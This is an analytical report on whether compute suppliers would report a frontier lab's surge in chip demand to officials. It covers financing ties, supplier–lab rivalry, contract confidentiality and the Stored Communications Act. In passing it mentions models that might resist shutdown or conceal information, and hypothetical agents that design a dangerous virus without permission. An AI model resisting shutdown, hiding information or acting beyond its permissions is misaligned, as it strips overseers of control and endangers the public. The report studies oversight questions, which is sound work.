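Nvidia's shareholdings reached $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. The Next Web reports that Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. A lab can spend such an investment on capacity from a cloud company, which then orders servers from a server maker, which buys chips from Nvidia. Critics call this circular financing, because Nvidia's money returns to it as revenue.

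This appeals to a chip maker because chips sell for much more than they cost to make. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 71.1 percent for the year to January, so each dollar of sales cost about 29 cents to produce. Suppose that the whole $30 billion Nvidia invested in OpenAI came back as chip orders. Nvidia would recover its $30 billion and spend $8.7 billion making the chips, so the stake would have a net cost of $8.7 billion before tax and other expenses. In practice, much of the money goes to builders, electricity companies, staff and the cloud provider's own profit. If only half came back, the stake would cost $19.3 billion.

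Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom is more direct. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes worth up to $42 billion that Anthropic can use only to pay rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. For rent paid this way, Broadcom accepts debt instead of cash and adds interest every quarter, normally at 9 percent a year. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose both a customer and the money it had lent.

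The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the US mortgage market, thinks Nvidia is overreaching by financing its own customers. Axios' *Nvidia almighty* reports a related worry, that nobody can tell how much of the demand for chips depends on Nvidia's money. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replies that the demand comes first, and that Nvidia helps finance labs that need more computing power than they can finance alone. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that the investments would bring "tremendous returns" and that "the risk is low".

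Kress's account is plausible for the labs, which have fast-growing revenue from customers who don't get their money from Nvidia. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, against $1.2 billion a year earlier. Nvidia's investments in labs could also explain only a small part of its sales. Its revenue in the latest reported quarter was $96.2 billion, so even if labs had spent the entire $50 billion on its chips within one year, that would be about 13 percent of its sales at the same rate. The Next Web finds the criticism stronger where Nvidia both owns part of a company and has promised to buy from it. For example, Nvidia has agreed to buy $6.3 billion of capacity from CoreWeave, in which it holds shares. But CoreWeave has other large clients, including Meta, and said it would spend Nvidia's latest $2 billion on things such as land, power and staff rather than on Nvidia chips.

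Circular financing affects reporting even if the demand is genuine, because it changes what a supplier expects and wants from its client. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in three parts, releasing each when Anthropic reaches a set amount of computing capacity. If Anthropic reached one of these milestones a year early, Amazon's staff might well see this as a success rather than a warning. Google's terms could make it more alert, because it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and so has a reason to follow Anthropic's sales as well as its orders. A sharp rise in orders without a similar rise in sales would suggest that Anthropic wanted the chips for its own use.

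### Would an owner stay silent to protect its shares?

The argument that a supplier would stay silent because it owns part of a lab rests on four premises. The stake has to be large enough to matter to the supplier. The unusual demand has to be a sign of progress that will make the lab more valuable. A report has to threaten that value by bringing regulation. The people who decide whether to report have to take the stake into account.

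Suppliers' stakes in labs vary widely relative to the suppliers' own value. At the planned listing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth around 5 percent of Amazon's market value, and Google's around 4 percent of its parent company's. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is about half a percent of Nvidia's value. Asianet Newsable calculated that each dollar of Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. If a report cut a $74 share price by 10 percent, Amazon would lose about $14 billion, or half a percent of its market value. Amazon's managers would notice that loss, but it wouldn't endanger the company.

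Suppliers that own stakes in labs have gained from the labs' growth. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's gain is larger. According to Game Industry Library's summary of a Microsoft quarterly report, Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of a promised $13 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2025, for a stake that OpenAI valued at more than ten times as much.

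An order for chips doesn't always point to further gains, since the lab may want them for a project that fails. But investors are paying partly for automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will fall behind its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. An owner that had read these documents would expect heavy internal use, and might welcome a jump in research demand that would worry an official.

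The premise that a report would bring regulation is much weaker. An official who receives a confidential call may only ask the lab a question. If the news reached the stock market, investors might take it as evidence that the lab was ahead, and the share price could rise. A report could also lead to new rules for the whole industry, but these would take time and would bind the lab's competitors too.

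Owning stakes in several labs further complicates a supplier's incentives. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nvidia has invested in both of them and in the owner of xAI. If a report slowed only one of these labs, the others might gain customers, and the supplier would recover part of its loss. If the report led to rules that slowed all of them, the supplier would lose on every stake. These investments therefore give it little reason to keep one lab's unusual demand secret, but a strong reason to avoid prompting regulation of the whole industry.

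It is also unclear whether the shares would influence the people who handle the order. Sales staff and engineers deal with requests for chips, while other managers look after the investment, and the sales team may not know what the stake is worth. The shares would matter more to senior executives, who would almost certainly be involved in a decision to call a government.

Owners also lose money if a lab has a serious accident, which counts against the whole argument. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns of models that might resist shutdown or conceal information, and devotes about 80 pages to risks. Amazon must keep its shares for between six months and a year after the listing, so it couldn't sell them quickly if it saw signs of trouble. An owner in that position should want somebody to investigate a dangerous project before it goes wrong.

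This reply works only if a report would make an accident noticeably less likely. Suppose a report would cost the lab 5 percent of its value and an accident would destroy all of it. An owner thinking only of its shares would then gain from reporting if the report reduced the chance of an accident by more than 5 percentage points. The size of the owner's stake doesn't change this threshold, because it scales both losses equally. Five points is a lot to expect from one call about an ambiguous order. The owner's calculation also leaves out most of the harm to other people. A shareholder can normally lose no more than its investment, so it has too little reason to prevent the accidents that would be worst for the public.

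### Would a seller stay silent to keep its client?

A supplier can fear losing a lab as a client even if it owns no shares in the lab. The argument is that the lab's future orders are worth a great deal, that the lab would find out which supplier had reported it and take its business elsewhere, and that the supplier couldn't replace that business.

Microsoft's and Oracle's contracts with OpenAI support the claim about value. The lab would also have a fair chance of identifying the source. If an official asked about an order the lab had placed with only one provider, few others could have reported it. The source would be harder to identify if several suppliers had received similar orders, or if the official waited and included the question in a routine review.

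Whether the lab would leave depends largely on its contracts. Anthropic has to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. Mint reports that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, and that it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement. If Anthropic moved its work elsewhere in anger, it would therefore still owe Amazon the money. But if Amazon broke a promise of confidentiality by flagging an order, and the breach was serious enough to let Anthropic cancel, Amazon would risk losing the whole sum.

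A minimum purchase commitment also covers only what the lab has already promised to buy. Unusual demand often exceeds that, and the supplier has no guarantee of winning the next contract. Labs have become freer to choose their suppliers. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing needs in October 2025. According to UA.News, Anthropic has built software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to depend less on any single supplier. It also plans to lease capacity in data centres that partners run for it, through a programme called Anthropic Direct.

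It would still be costly for a lab to punish one of the large clouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own platforms, and these sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The clouds earn a fee on each sale. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters report, estimates that the fee was about 16 cents per dollar in 2025. If the relationship broke down, the cloud would lose its fees and the lab would lose a major route to its customers. Anthropic warns that its reliance on a few partners could lead to conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing power, so the lab also has reason to fear a quarrel. Oracle and the neoclouds are less protected because they mainly offer computing capacity.

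A supplier that lost one lab as a customer might also be able to offer its chips to another while computing power is scarce. Anthropic states in its prospectus that demand from its customers has consistently exceeded the computing power it has. Labs already rent even from a competitor's owner, as Anthropic does under its contract with SpaceX, which owns xAI.

Reselling the capacity could be difficult. Amazon built its Rainier campus for Anthropic and equipped it with Amazon's own chips, so a new tenant might first have to adapt its software. Few companies could take over a contract worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and they could bargain hard if they knew the previous tenant had left. Demand could also fall in the years before the supplier finishes a planned building. Most importantly, the other buyers are also labs, and they might hesitate to give a provider their own research if they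 heard it had reported a client that had broken no law. A chip shortage would force some of them to accept the risk, but the damage to the provider's reputation could hurt it long after the shortage ended.

A seller has one commercial reason to look closely at unusual demand. It has to pay for land, buildings and chips before a lab pays to use them. Sean points out that Anthropic's guaranteed payments fall due only as cloud providers deliver the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would together cost about $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its recent rate of revenue. Anthropic has over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, but a supplier asked to build still more would want to know where the money would come from.

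The supplier would ask much the same questions as an official. If the lab expects more paying customers, it should be able to show rising sales. If it wants the chips for its own agents, the supplier needs to know whether investors will keep funding work that brings in no revenue yet. Long contracts somewhat weaken the supplier's motive to ask. Microsoft's managers said in January 2026 that clients had already booked most of the chips it was buying, in many cases for their entire useful life. A supplier with such bookings can worry less about what the chips are for, as long as it trusts the client to pay.

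Even a supplier with serious doubts about the order would be more likely to demand a deposit, shorten its commitment or build more slowly than to call a government, since those first three steps would protect its money without exposing the client. But because the supplier needs to check demand, it may already have asked the lab what the chips are for and kept a record of the answer.

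## Suppliers as rivals of the labs they serve

Several suppliers also develop AI models, some of which compete with the lab's own. If one of these suppliers asks a lab why it wants more chips, it may be able to use the answer to compete with the lab as well as to plan its buildings.

### Where suppliers and labs compete

Google is the most direct competitor. It rents computing power to Anthropic, while Google DeepMind develops Gemini, which competes with Claude. Amazon and Microsoft also train models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied all three companies' partnerships with labs. Its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), notes that each company sells its own models on the same platform as its partner's. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat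 from" it.

SpaceX became both a lab and a supplier within a few months. It merged with xAI in February 2026 and then began renting out data centres built for xAI's chatbot, Grok. Its clients include Anthropic, Google and, according to *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (Axios, 2026), a smaller developer called Reflection. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had technical trouble linking the Colossus 1 site in Memphis to its other data centres. By November, SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had warned that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI.

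Nvidia competes with labs less directly. It publishes open models, which anyone can download and run, and in September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing them. Open models can take customers from labs that charge for access, but running them still requires chips. Some labs are also becoming Nvidia's rivals. OpenAI, for example, is designing its own chip with Broadcom. If that chip works well, Nvidia may notice an unexpected fall in orders for its own chips.

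Oracle and CoreWeave don't develop frontier models, so they have little reason to treat a lab as a competitor.

### Three ways to use the knowledge

Suppose the provider in the opening example also runs an AI lab and learns that its client wants twice as many chips for internal research. The provider could tell a government, use the knowledge in its own planning, or slow the client's supply.

A provider's easiest option is to use the knowledge itself. Its executives might conclude that research agents have become worth the money, and move some of their own lab's chips to the same work. The client would probably never find out. In the FTC study, one cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what AI infrastructure would need over several years. The company was discussing the design of chips and data centres, and the study doesn't show that it used a sudden order against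 its partner. But the same forecast could help its own researchers decide what to work on. The provider wouldn't learn how its rival's work succeeded, only that the rival had found something worth expanding, and using the information might break its contract.

The provider could also slow the client down by offering the extra chips late or not at all. Unusual demand often exceeds what the provider has promised, so refusing it may not break any commitment, and US courts seldom force a company to supply a rival. When chips are scarce, the client can't easily tell a real shortage from an excuse. A cloud company with its own lab has another use for the chips. One company told the FTC that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

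SpaceX's contract with Anthropic shows how much revenue a supplier can give up by taking capacity back for its own use. Musk said in May that SpaceX had asked for a short lease so that it could reclaim capacity if its own needs rose sharply, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). At the time, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and its clients, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*

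Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found that Anthropic's October filing put the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. That was about two and a half times the rent disclosed in May, so SpaceX saw a competitor's demand grow very quickly. Either side can still end the deal with 90 days' notice, but not before January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. If SpaceX then took the capacity back, it would give up about $9.3 billion a quarter, about twice the $4.7 billion in revenue its whole business had in the first quarter of 2026. It would need a very profitable use for the chips to make up for the lost rent.

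Telling a government would usually be a supplier's least attractive choice. Officials might do nothing, and if the report led to new rules, these would probably bind the supplier's own lab too. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX would all have to explain how much computing power they used internally. Google would also have to worry about SpaceX, which sees some of Google's demand and could report it in turn. Officials might also distrust a warning from a competitor.

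A supplier whose own lab is far behind might favor reporting a rival, because rules that applied only to the most capable models would slow its competitors first. A confidential report might also lead to an inquiry into one lab without any new rules. If that lab has many suppliers, reporting could hold it back more effectively than withholding chips, since a supplier can withhold only its own, while a government could potentially stop a project on every supplier's chips. But the supplier would have to believe that officials would act, and mainly against its rival. Most suppliers with a lab of their own would probably prefer to use what they know without reporting it.

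### What the FTC and the UK authority examined

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to answer questions about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law. The orders covered contracts, the reasons for each deal, regular meetings and senior managers' documents about competition. Staff received information until September 2024 and published their report in January 2025. They removed many details to protect business secrets, so readers often can't tell which company a finding concerns.

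The staff found that cloud companies could learn far more from these partnerships than from telemetry. One could follow its partner's weekly revenue and customer updates. At least one contract required the partners to exchange financial and performance data, and in at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other. One cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another saw its partnership as a stopgap until its own models were competitive. A cloud company with this much access could judge whether a large order matched a lab's sales, and might already know which project the chips were for.

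Cloud companies that sell many developers' models can see how often customers use each one, whether or not the developer is a partner. At least one company has used these figures in its business decisions. The figures would also help a cloud company notice when a lab's orders for computing power were growing faster than its sales on the platform, though the company would have to allow for the lab's sales elsewhere.

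Staff also looked at how hard it would be for a lab to change suppliers. Spending commitments, exclusive contracts and fees for moving data out can tie a lab to one cloud. Amazon and Google offered their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that relied on those chips could not change clouds without also changing chips. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership. When switching is hard, a supplier is less likely to lose a client by reporting it, but a supplier that competes with its client can also slow it down more easily.

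In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by fellow FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the staff's report but called its discussion of possible effects on competition speculation. He advised readers to skip that discussion, which includes the staff's inferences about sensitive information and switching costs, or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He praised the insights the report drew from company documents. The staff also said they were not judging whether anyone had broken the law. The report is therefore good evidence of what cloud companies could learn, but much weaker evidence that they misused it.

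The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the same partnerships counted as mergers. In September 2024 it decided that Anthropic's UK business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The CMA had no power to go further under merger law, so it did not rule on whether the partnerships harmed competition or whether a cloud company might misuse a lab's data.

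A separate CMA inquiry into cloud services ended in July 2025. The inquiry group found that competition was not working well and recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft a special status under which it could set rules for their conduct. The inquiry was mainly about the cost and difficulty of changing providers.

### Barriers between a cloud business and a model team

A cloud company can try to stop its model team from seeing what clients do by setting up an information barrier, which combines written rules with technical limits on who can open which records. The company can also log every access and restrict staff from moving between the cloud and model teams. Banks use similar barriers to separate employees who advise on mergers from those who trade shares.

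These barriers protect a lab's code and data better than they hide the size of its orders. Few people at the cloud company need to read a client's code, but whoever divides scarce chips between clients and the company's own lab needs to know what each wants. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors in January 2026 that the company divided new chips among cloud clients, its own products and its research teams. An executive making these decisions can favour the company's lab without telling its researchers anything about the client.

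Outsiders can only partly check whether a supplier keeps client data from its own model team. The large cloud companies publicly promise not to train their models on business clients' content without permission. They also hire independent auditors to test their access controls, and clients can usually read the reports. But a promise about content doesn't necessarily cover billing records, forecasts or telemetry. The FTC study also gives a reason to be cautious about claims of separate teams. One cloud company said publicly that the team handling its investment in a lab was separate from the team negotiating the lab's cloud spending, but internal documents suggested that several companies regarded the investment and the spending as linked. This shows that separate teams can still work towards a shared plan, though not that client data reached a model team.

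A regulator can examine how a supplier uses customer data more closely than a lab can. The European Commission investigated whether Amazon used confidential data about independent sellers to help its own retail business. In December 2022, Amazon committed to stop using such data to compete with those sellers, with an independent trustee to monitor compliance. A trustee at a cloud company could inspect access logs and interview staff. A lab would have to negotiate similar rights in its contract, and might struggle to get them.

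A strict barrier could also make a useful report less likely, because it would keep a client's orders hidden from researchers in the supplier's own lab. Those researchers might understand at once why a client suddenly wanted chips for thousands of agents, while a salesperson might see only a welcome order.

### Why suppliers can't simply compare notes

If a lab split a large order among several suppliers, the suppliers could detect it by sharing their order figures, but this would be legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging sensitive information can contribute to a violation or be one itself. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all knew what Anthropic had ordered from each of them, they would know how badly it needed chips and where else it could turn. They could then keep prices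 high without discussing them. Suppliers with their own labs would also learn about a competitor's plans.

A court would consider the purpose and effects of the exchange, so sharing for safety reasons would not automatically be illegal. But a company that loses such a case may have to pay three times the damage it caused, so its lawyers would probably advise against sharing without clear official approval.

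US authorities used to offer guidance on which information exchanges they would normally leave alone. An outside party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, none could provide more than a quarter of any figure, and nobody could be able to tell which data came from which company. The authorities wrote this guidance for healthcare, but other industries also relied on it until it was withdrawn in 2023. Four suppliers sharing current orders from one named lab would have failed most of these tests. Waiting three months would also make the information much less useful as a warning.

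Suppliers could avoid most of this risk if each reported separately to a government office, which then added up the figures. They would not have to agree on anything or see each other's data. Competition law is therefore a bigger obstacle to suppliers investigating a client together than to one of them reporting the client to an official.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from different developers, after a rival bought it. OpenAI was supplying Cursor with models rather than computing power. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion to compete with the coding agents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end Cursor's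 access on 12 November and withhold future models in the meantime.

OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter, which Musk had bought and which is now part of SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. A clause in Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

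Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, objected that his company had worked closely with OpenAI for years and trusted it to be "neutral infrastructure", as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. He said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic and that he was trying to resolve the dispute. Within hours, Anthropic offered more computing capacity for Claude on Cursor, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*.

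OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since it sells Codex, a competing tool. IDC's market analysis *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon. OpenAI's concern about its terms may still have been sincere. Programmers could keep using its models in Cursor through their own accounts, so the cutoff would have been only partial.

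OpenAI reversed the decision before it took effect. It extended Cursor's access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX. bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. The deal also gives Cursor, now called Grok Build, access to OpenAI's Astra models. The companies disclosed no financial terms.

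The dispute shows that a supplier with doubts about a rival can use its contract to demand better terms without a government's help. The supplier in this case could also change its mind three months later, whereas one that reports a client to an official can't withdraw the information so easily. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to settle. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guess that SpaceX would like OpenAI to become a major client of its data centres. Nothing confirms this, but if OpenAI rented chips there, SpaceX could see when OpenAI's demand changed.

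## What confidentiality forbids and what it leaves open

A US supplier that tells a government about a lab's order may be breaking its contract with the lab, a federal privacy law or trade-secret law. Which of these apply depends on the supplier. The standard terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, don't stop it from discussing how many chips a client rents, but the privacy law probably stops it from telling a federal agency. That law probably doesn't apply to Nvidia when it sells chips, though Nvidia's contracts may still forbid disclosure.

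### What the contracts say

Cloud companies publish standard terms for ordinary customers, but a frontier lab negotiates its own contract, which usually stays secret. CoreWeave, however, has filed two large ones with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), with some passages removed. One is its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, from May 2025. By that September, its deals with OpenAI were worth about $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025). The other is its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which also develops AI models. The table compares these contracts with the public terms of AWS (2026), Microsoft and Google Cloud (2025).

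| Agreement | Are usage and order volumes confidential? | When can the supplier tell an authority without consent? | Must it tell the client first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, public terms | No clause protects them | No limit on volumes; for the client's content, only to comply with the law or a binding order | For content, yes, unless the law forbids it |
| Microsoft, public terms | Probably | When the law requires it | Yes, if the law allows |
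| Google Cloud, public terms | Orders probably are; Google's own measurements are less clear | Under legal process | It must make reasonable efforts, with some exceptions |
| CoreWeave with OpenAI | Orders are; usage very probably is | Under an order from a court or competent government body, or when the law requires it | It must make reasonable efforts |
| CoreWeave with Meta | Yes | As with OpenAI, and also to deal with fraud or security problems | It must make reasonable efforts |

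AWS defines content as the software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer puts on its service, plus the results of the customer's computing. This definition doesn't cover the number of chips a customer rents. Billing details count as account information, which AWS handles under its *Privacy Notice*, a document about personal information. The confidentiality clause in the customer agreement protects only AWS. It forbids customers from revealing even that they are negotiating with AWS, so a lab on standard terms would have to keep its request for more chips secret, but AWS would not. However, some customers have separate non-disclosure agreements, according to AWS's service terms, and a lab spending billions of dollars almost certainly has one.

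Microsoft's standard customer agreement requires both sides to protect any non-public information that a reasonable person would understand to be confidential, which probably includes a lab's sudden order. Google's public terms are similar, but they protect information that one side discloses to the other. That includes the forecasts and orders a lab gives Google, but it is less clear whether it includes the power readings Google takes from its own machines. Terms that Google Cloud (2019) wrote for US government customers let each side reveal the other's confidential information only with consent or under legal process.

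CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is clearer. It makes the existence and terms of every order form confidential to both companies, so CoreWeave can't treat a large order as its own information to share. It also protects confidential facts that either side learns "through inspection or observation", which very probably include telemetry. Even if a government orders disclosure, CoreWeave may reveal only what its lawyers consider legally required. An official's informal request would not permit disclosure, and the main text contains no exception for public safety.

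The same contract limits what CoreWeave can find out. CoreWeave may collect statistics about its own performance, such as error rates and capacity use, but no other logging data about how the service operates. Running a classifier to work out whether OpenAI was training a model would probably break this rule, since CoreWeave doesn't need to know that to keep the machines running.

Meta accepted looser limits on monitoring. CoreWeave can collect statistics on how Meta uses the service and use them for its own business purposes, as long as they don't identify Meta. It could probably give an official a total for many clients, although a sudden jump might reveal which large client was responsible. Anything else CoreWeave learns in connection with the contract is Meta's confidential information. CoreWeave has to delete that information once the services are complete and it no longer needs it,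 unless the law requires otherwise, so the records might be gone if an official asked for them a year after the contract ended.

Meta's contract also contains a clause that could permit a voluntary report. CoreWeave reserves the right to disclose information to a government body to investigate credible risks to its network and hardware, or to address "fraud, security or technical issues". The clause would plainly apply if Meta's AI agents broke into CoreWeave's systems. The words around "security" are about keeping the service safe and working, so a lawyer would have to stretch the term to cover a worry about automated research. CoreWeave would also have to notify Meta where the law allowed, so it couldn't use the clause to report Meta secretly.

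A report that breached confidentiality could be expensive for the provider, because both contracts lift the general cap on damages for such breaches. OpenAI's contract also lets the injured side claim lost revenue. OpenAI would lose little money from a report that led nowhere, but if officials delayed a project because of it, OpenAI could try to recover the income it would have earned. It would have to prove that the report caused the delay. OpenAI could also end the contract over a material breach that CoreWeave failed to cure, and CoreWeave couldn't undo the disclosure.

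US courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy against a person who reported a crime, because the public interest in the report outweighs the promise. A supplier that reported a lawful order would have to argue that the value of an early warning about AI outweighs the promise even when there is no crime to report. No court has ruled on that argument.

The contracts also differ in what a worried supplier can do without telling anyone. AWS's public terms let it suspend a customer whose use of the service threatens a third party's security. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI lets it suspend service only in a few listed situations. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully, CoreWeave can seek compensation but can't end the contract for that reason.

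### The federal ban on voluntary reports

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects information that customers entrust to communications and computing companies. The key provision is section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2026). It covers two kinds of service offered to the public. Electronic communication services let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services provide computer storage or processing over a network. Renting out AI chips through a cloud fits the second definition well.

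The Act generally bars a provider from revealing the contents of communications to anyone. It protects customer records less strictly, but a provider still can't knowingly give a governmental entity "a record or other information pertaining to" a customer unless an exception applies. Another part of the Act lists the length of service, the types of service used and the source of payment among customer records, so a bill for twice as many chips almost certainly counts as a record. A request for chips that the lab hasn't yet received probably counts as "other information". But a lab that approaches a new provider may not be a customer yet, so the Act might leave that provider free to report the request.

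The Act defines a governmental entity as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a local government, which includes far more than the police. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, so a cloud company could break the law by describing a lab's order to the center's staff, even in a friendly technical briefing.

The table shows how the most relevant exceptions would apply to a lab that wants twice as many chips for internal research. Other exceptions cover court orders, subpoenas and reports of child sexual abuse material.

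| Exception | What it requires | Would it cover the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The customer lawfully agrees | Yes, if the lab agrees |
| Providing the service | Disclosure is a necessary part of providing it | Very unlikely |
| Protecting the provider | Disclosure is a necessary part of protecting its rights or property | Only if the lab is, for example, defrauding or attacking it |
| Emergency | The provider believes in good faith that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay | Not on the evidence of the order alone |

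Consent is the most practical of these. When it signs a contract, a lab could agree to let the provider report any order above a certain size, which would satisfy both the Act and the confidentiality clause. A lab might accept such a term if it wanted governments to believe its own statements about computing power, but one with a secret project would have strong reason to refuse.

The Act also lets a provider give customer records to anyone other than a governmental entity. Because the Act's definition of "governmental entity" covers only US bodies, it would let a cloud company tell a journalist, a research institute or the UK's AI Security Institute about an order that it couldn't mention to the Commerce Department. A confidentiality clause would usually still forbid this. Data brokers have exploited the same gap by buying records about people and selling them to US agencies. In April 2024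 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate did not. If a cloud company used a research institute as a go-between, a court might decide that the company had knowingly informed the government. No court has ruled on such an arrangement for records of computing power.

A customer can sue a provider that knowingly breaks the rule. The customer can claim its losses and any profit the provider made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages if the provider acted wilfully. A provider has a defence if it relied in good faith on, for example, a court order. A hyperscaler could probably afford the damages from one case, but it would worry about how its other customers would react to it breaking a privacy law that also protects them.

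### Could a surge in demand be an emergency?

Police typically use the emergency exception in kidnappings or suicide threats, when they need to find somebody at once. Congress removed the word "immediate" before "danger" in 2006. The test depends on what the provider believes in good faith, so a provider doesn't have to prove that anybody would have died. But it must believe that there is an emergency and that the disclosure can't wait.

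An order for twice as many chips falls well short of justifying a report. The provider knows little except that the lab is in a hurry. It may fear that faster AI research will one day cause a catastrophe, but this is a general risk with no known date or victim. If such a fear were enough, the provider could report almost any large order from a frontier lab, and the ban on disclosure would have very little effect.

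More information could change the answer. Suppose the lab's engineers tell the provider that their agents have been designing a dangerous virus without permission, and that they need more machines to trace what the agents did. The provider would know of a specific danger and have a reason to act quickly. In a less clear case, an account manager hears from a friend at the lab that its new model can't be controlled, and the lab asks for double the capacity the same afternoon. She may sincerely believe that lives are at risk, but she might have no good answer when her company's lawyers ask how the extra chips could lead to death or injury, and why an official has to know that day. No court has ruled whether the development of an AI system can create an emergency under the Act.

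Court decisions on police requests are only a limited guide to voluntary reports. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled for a phone company that had given police a customer's records after the police certified an emergency. A cloud company that contacted officials on its own initiative would have no such certificate. Spending two weeks deciding whether to contact them would also weaken its case.

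Congress receives some information about how providers use the exception. According to FindLaw's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2024), the annual report to Congress must include the number of accounts whose records providers voluntarily gave the Justice Department in emergencies. That figure would not include a provider's report to the Commerce Department.

### Which suppliers the Act covers

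An ordinary account on AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud is the easiest case, because these companies offer computer processing over a network to almost anybody who signs up and pays. The Justice Department's manual for prosecutors uses much the same test to decide whether a service is public. A lab with reserved capacity on one of these clouds probably has the same protection, because it is buying more of something other customers can buy too.

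It is harder to say whether the Act covers a data centre leased whole to one lab. If the owner supplies only the building, power and cooling, it provides no storage or processing, so the Act probably doesn't apply. If a cloud company also runs the servers, it provides processing, but it isn't obvious that it does so "to the public". The lab could argue that the company sells computing to many clients and has given this one its own site. The company could reply that nobody else can use the site, so this service is private.

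The closest decision is *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), in which a federal court in Illinois ruled that UOP did not offer email to the public by giving an outside consulting firm access to its internal system. UOP was not mainly in the business of selling email, whereas a cloud company is in the business of selling computing. No court has ruled on a data centre reserved for one AI lab. A cautious provider would probably assume that the Act applied, since staying silent would avoid the risk of violating it.

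A company that only sells chips is almost certainly outside the Act, because it neither carries messages for its customers nor processes their data. In 2005 a federal court in New York rejected the argument that the airline JetBlue became a provider under the Act by selling tickets through its website, and a chip maker doesn't become one by taking orders online either. Nvidia could therefore tell the Commerce Department about a large order without breaching section 2702, though it might breach a confidentiality agreement.

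Operators view the readings from Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, on Nvidia's web portal, so Nvidia might be providing them with a remote computing service. If so, the customer whose records the Act protects would be the cloud company that installed the tool, rather than the lab renting the chips. No court has ruled on a service of this kind.

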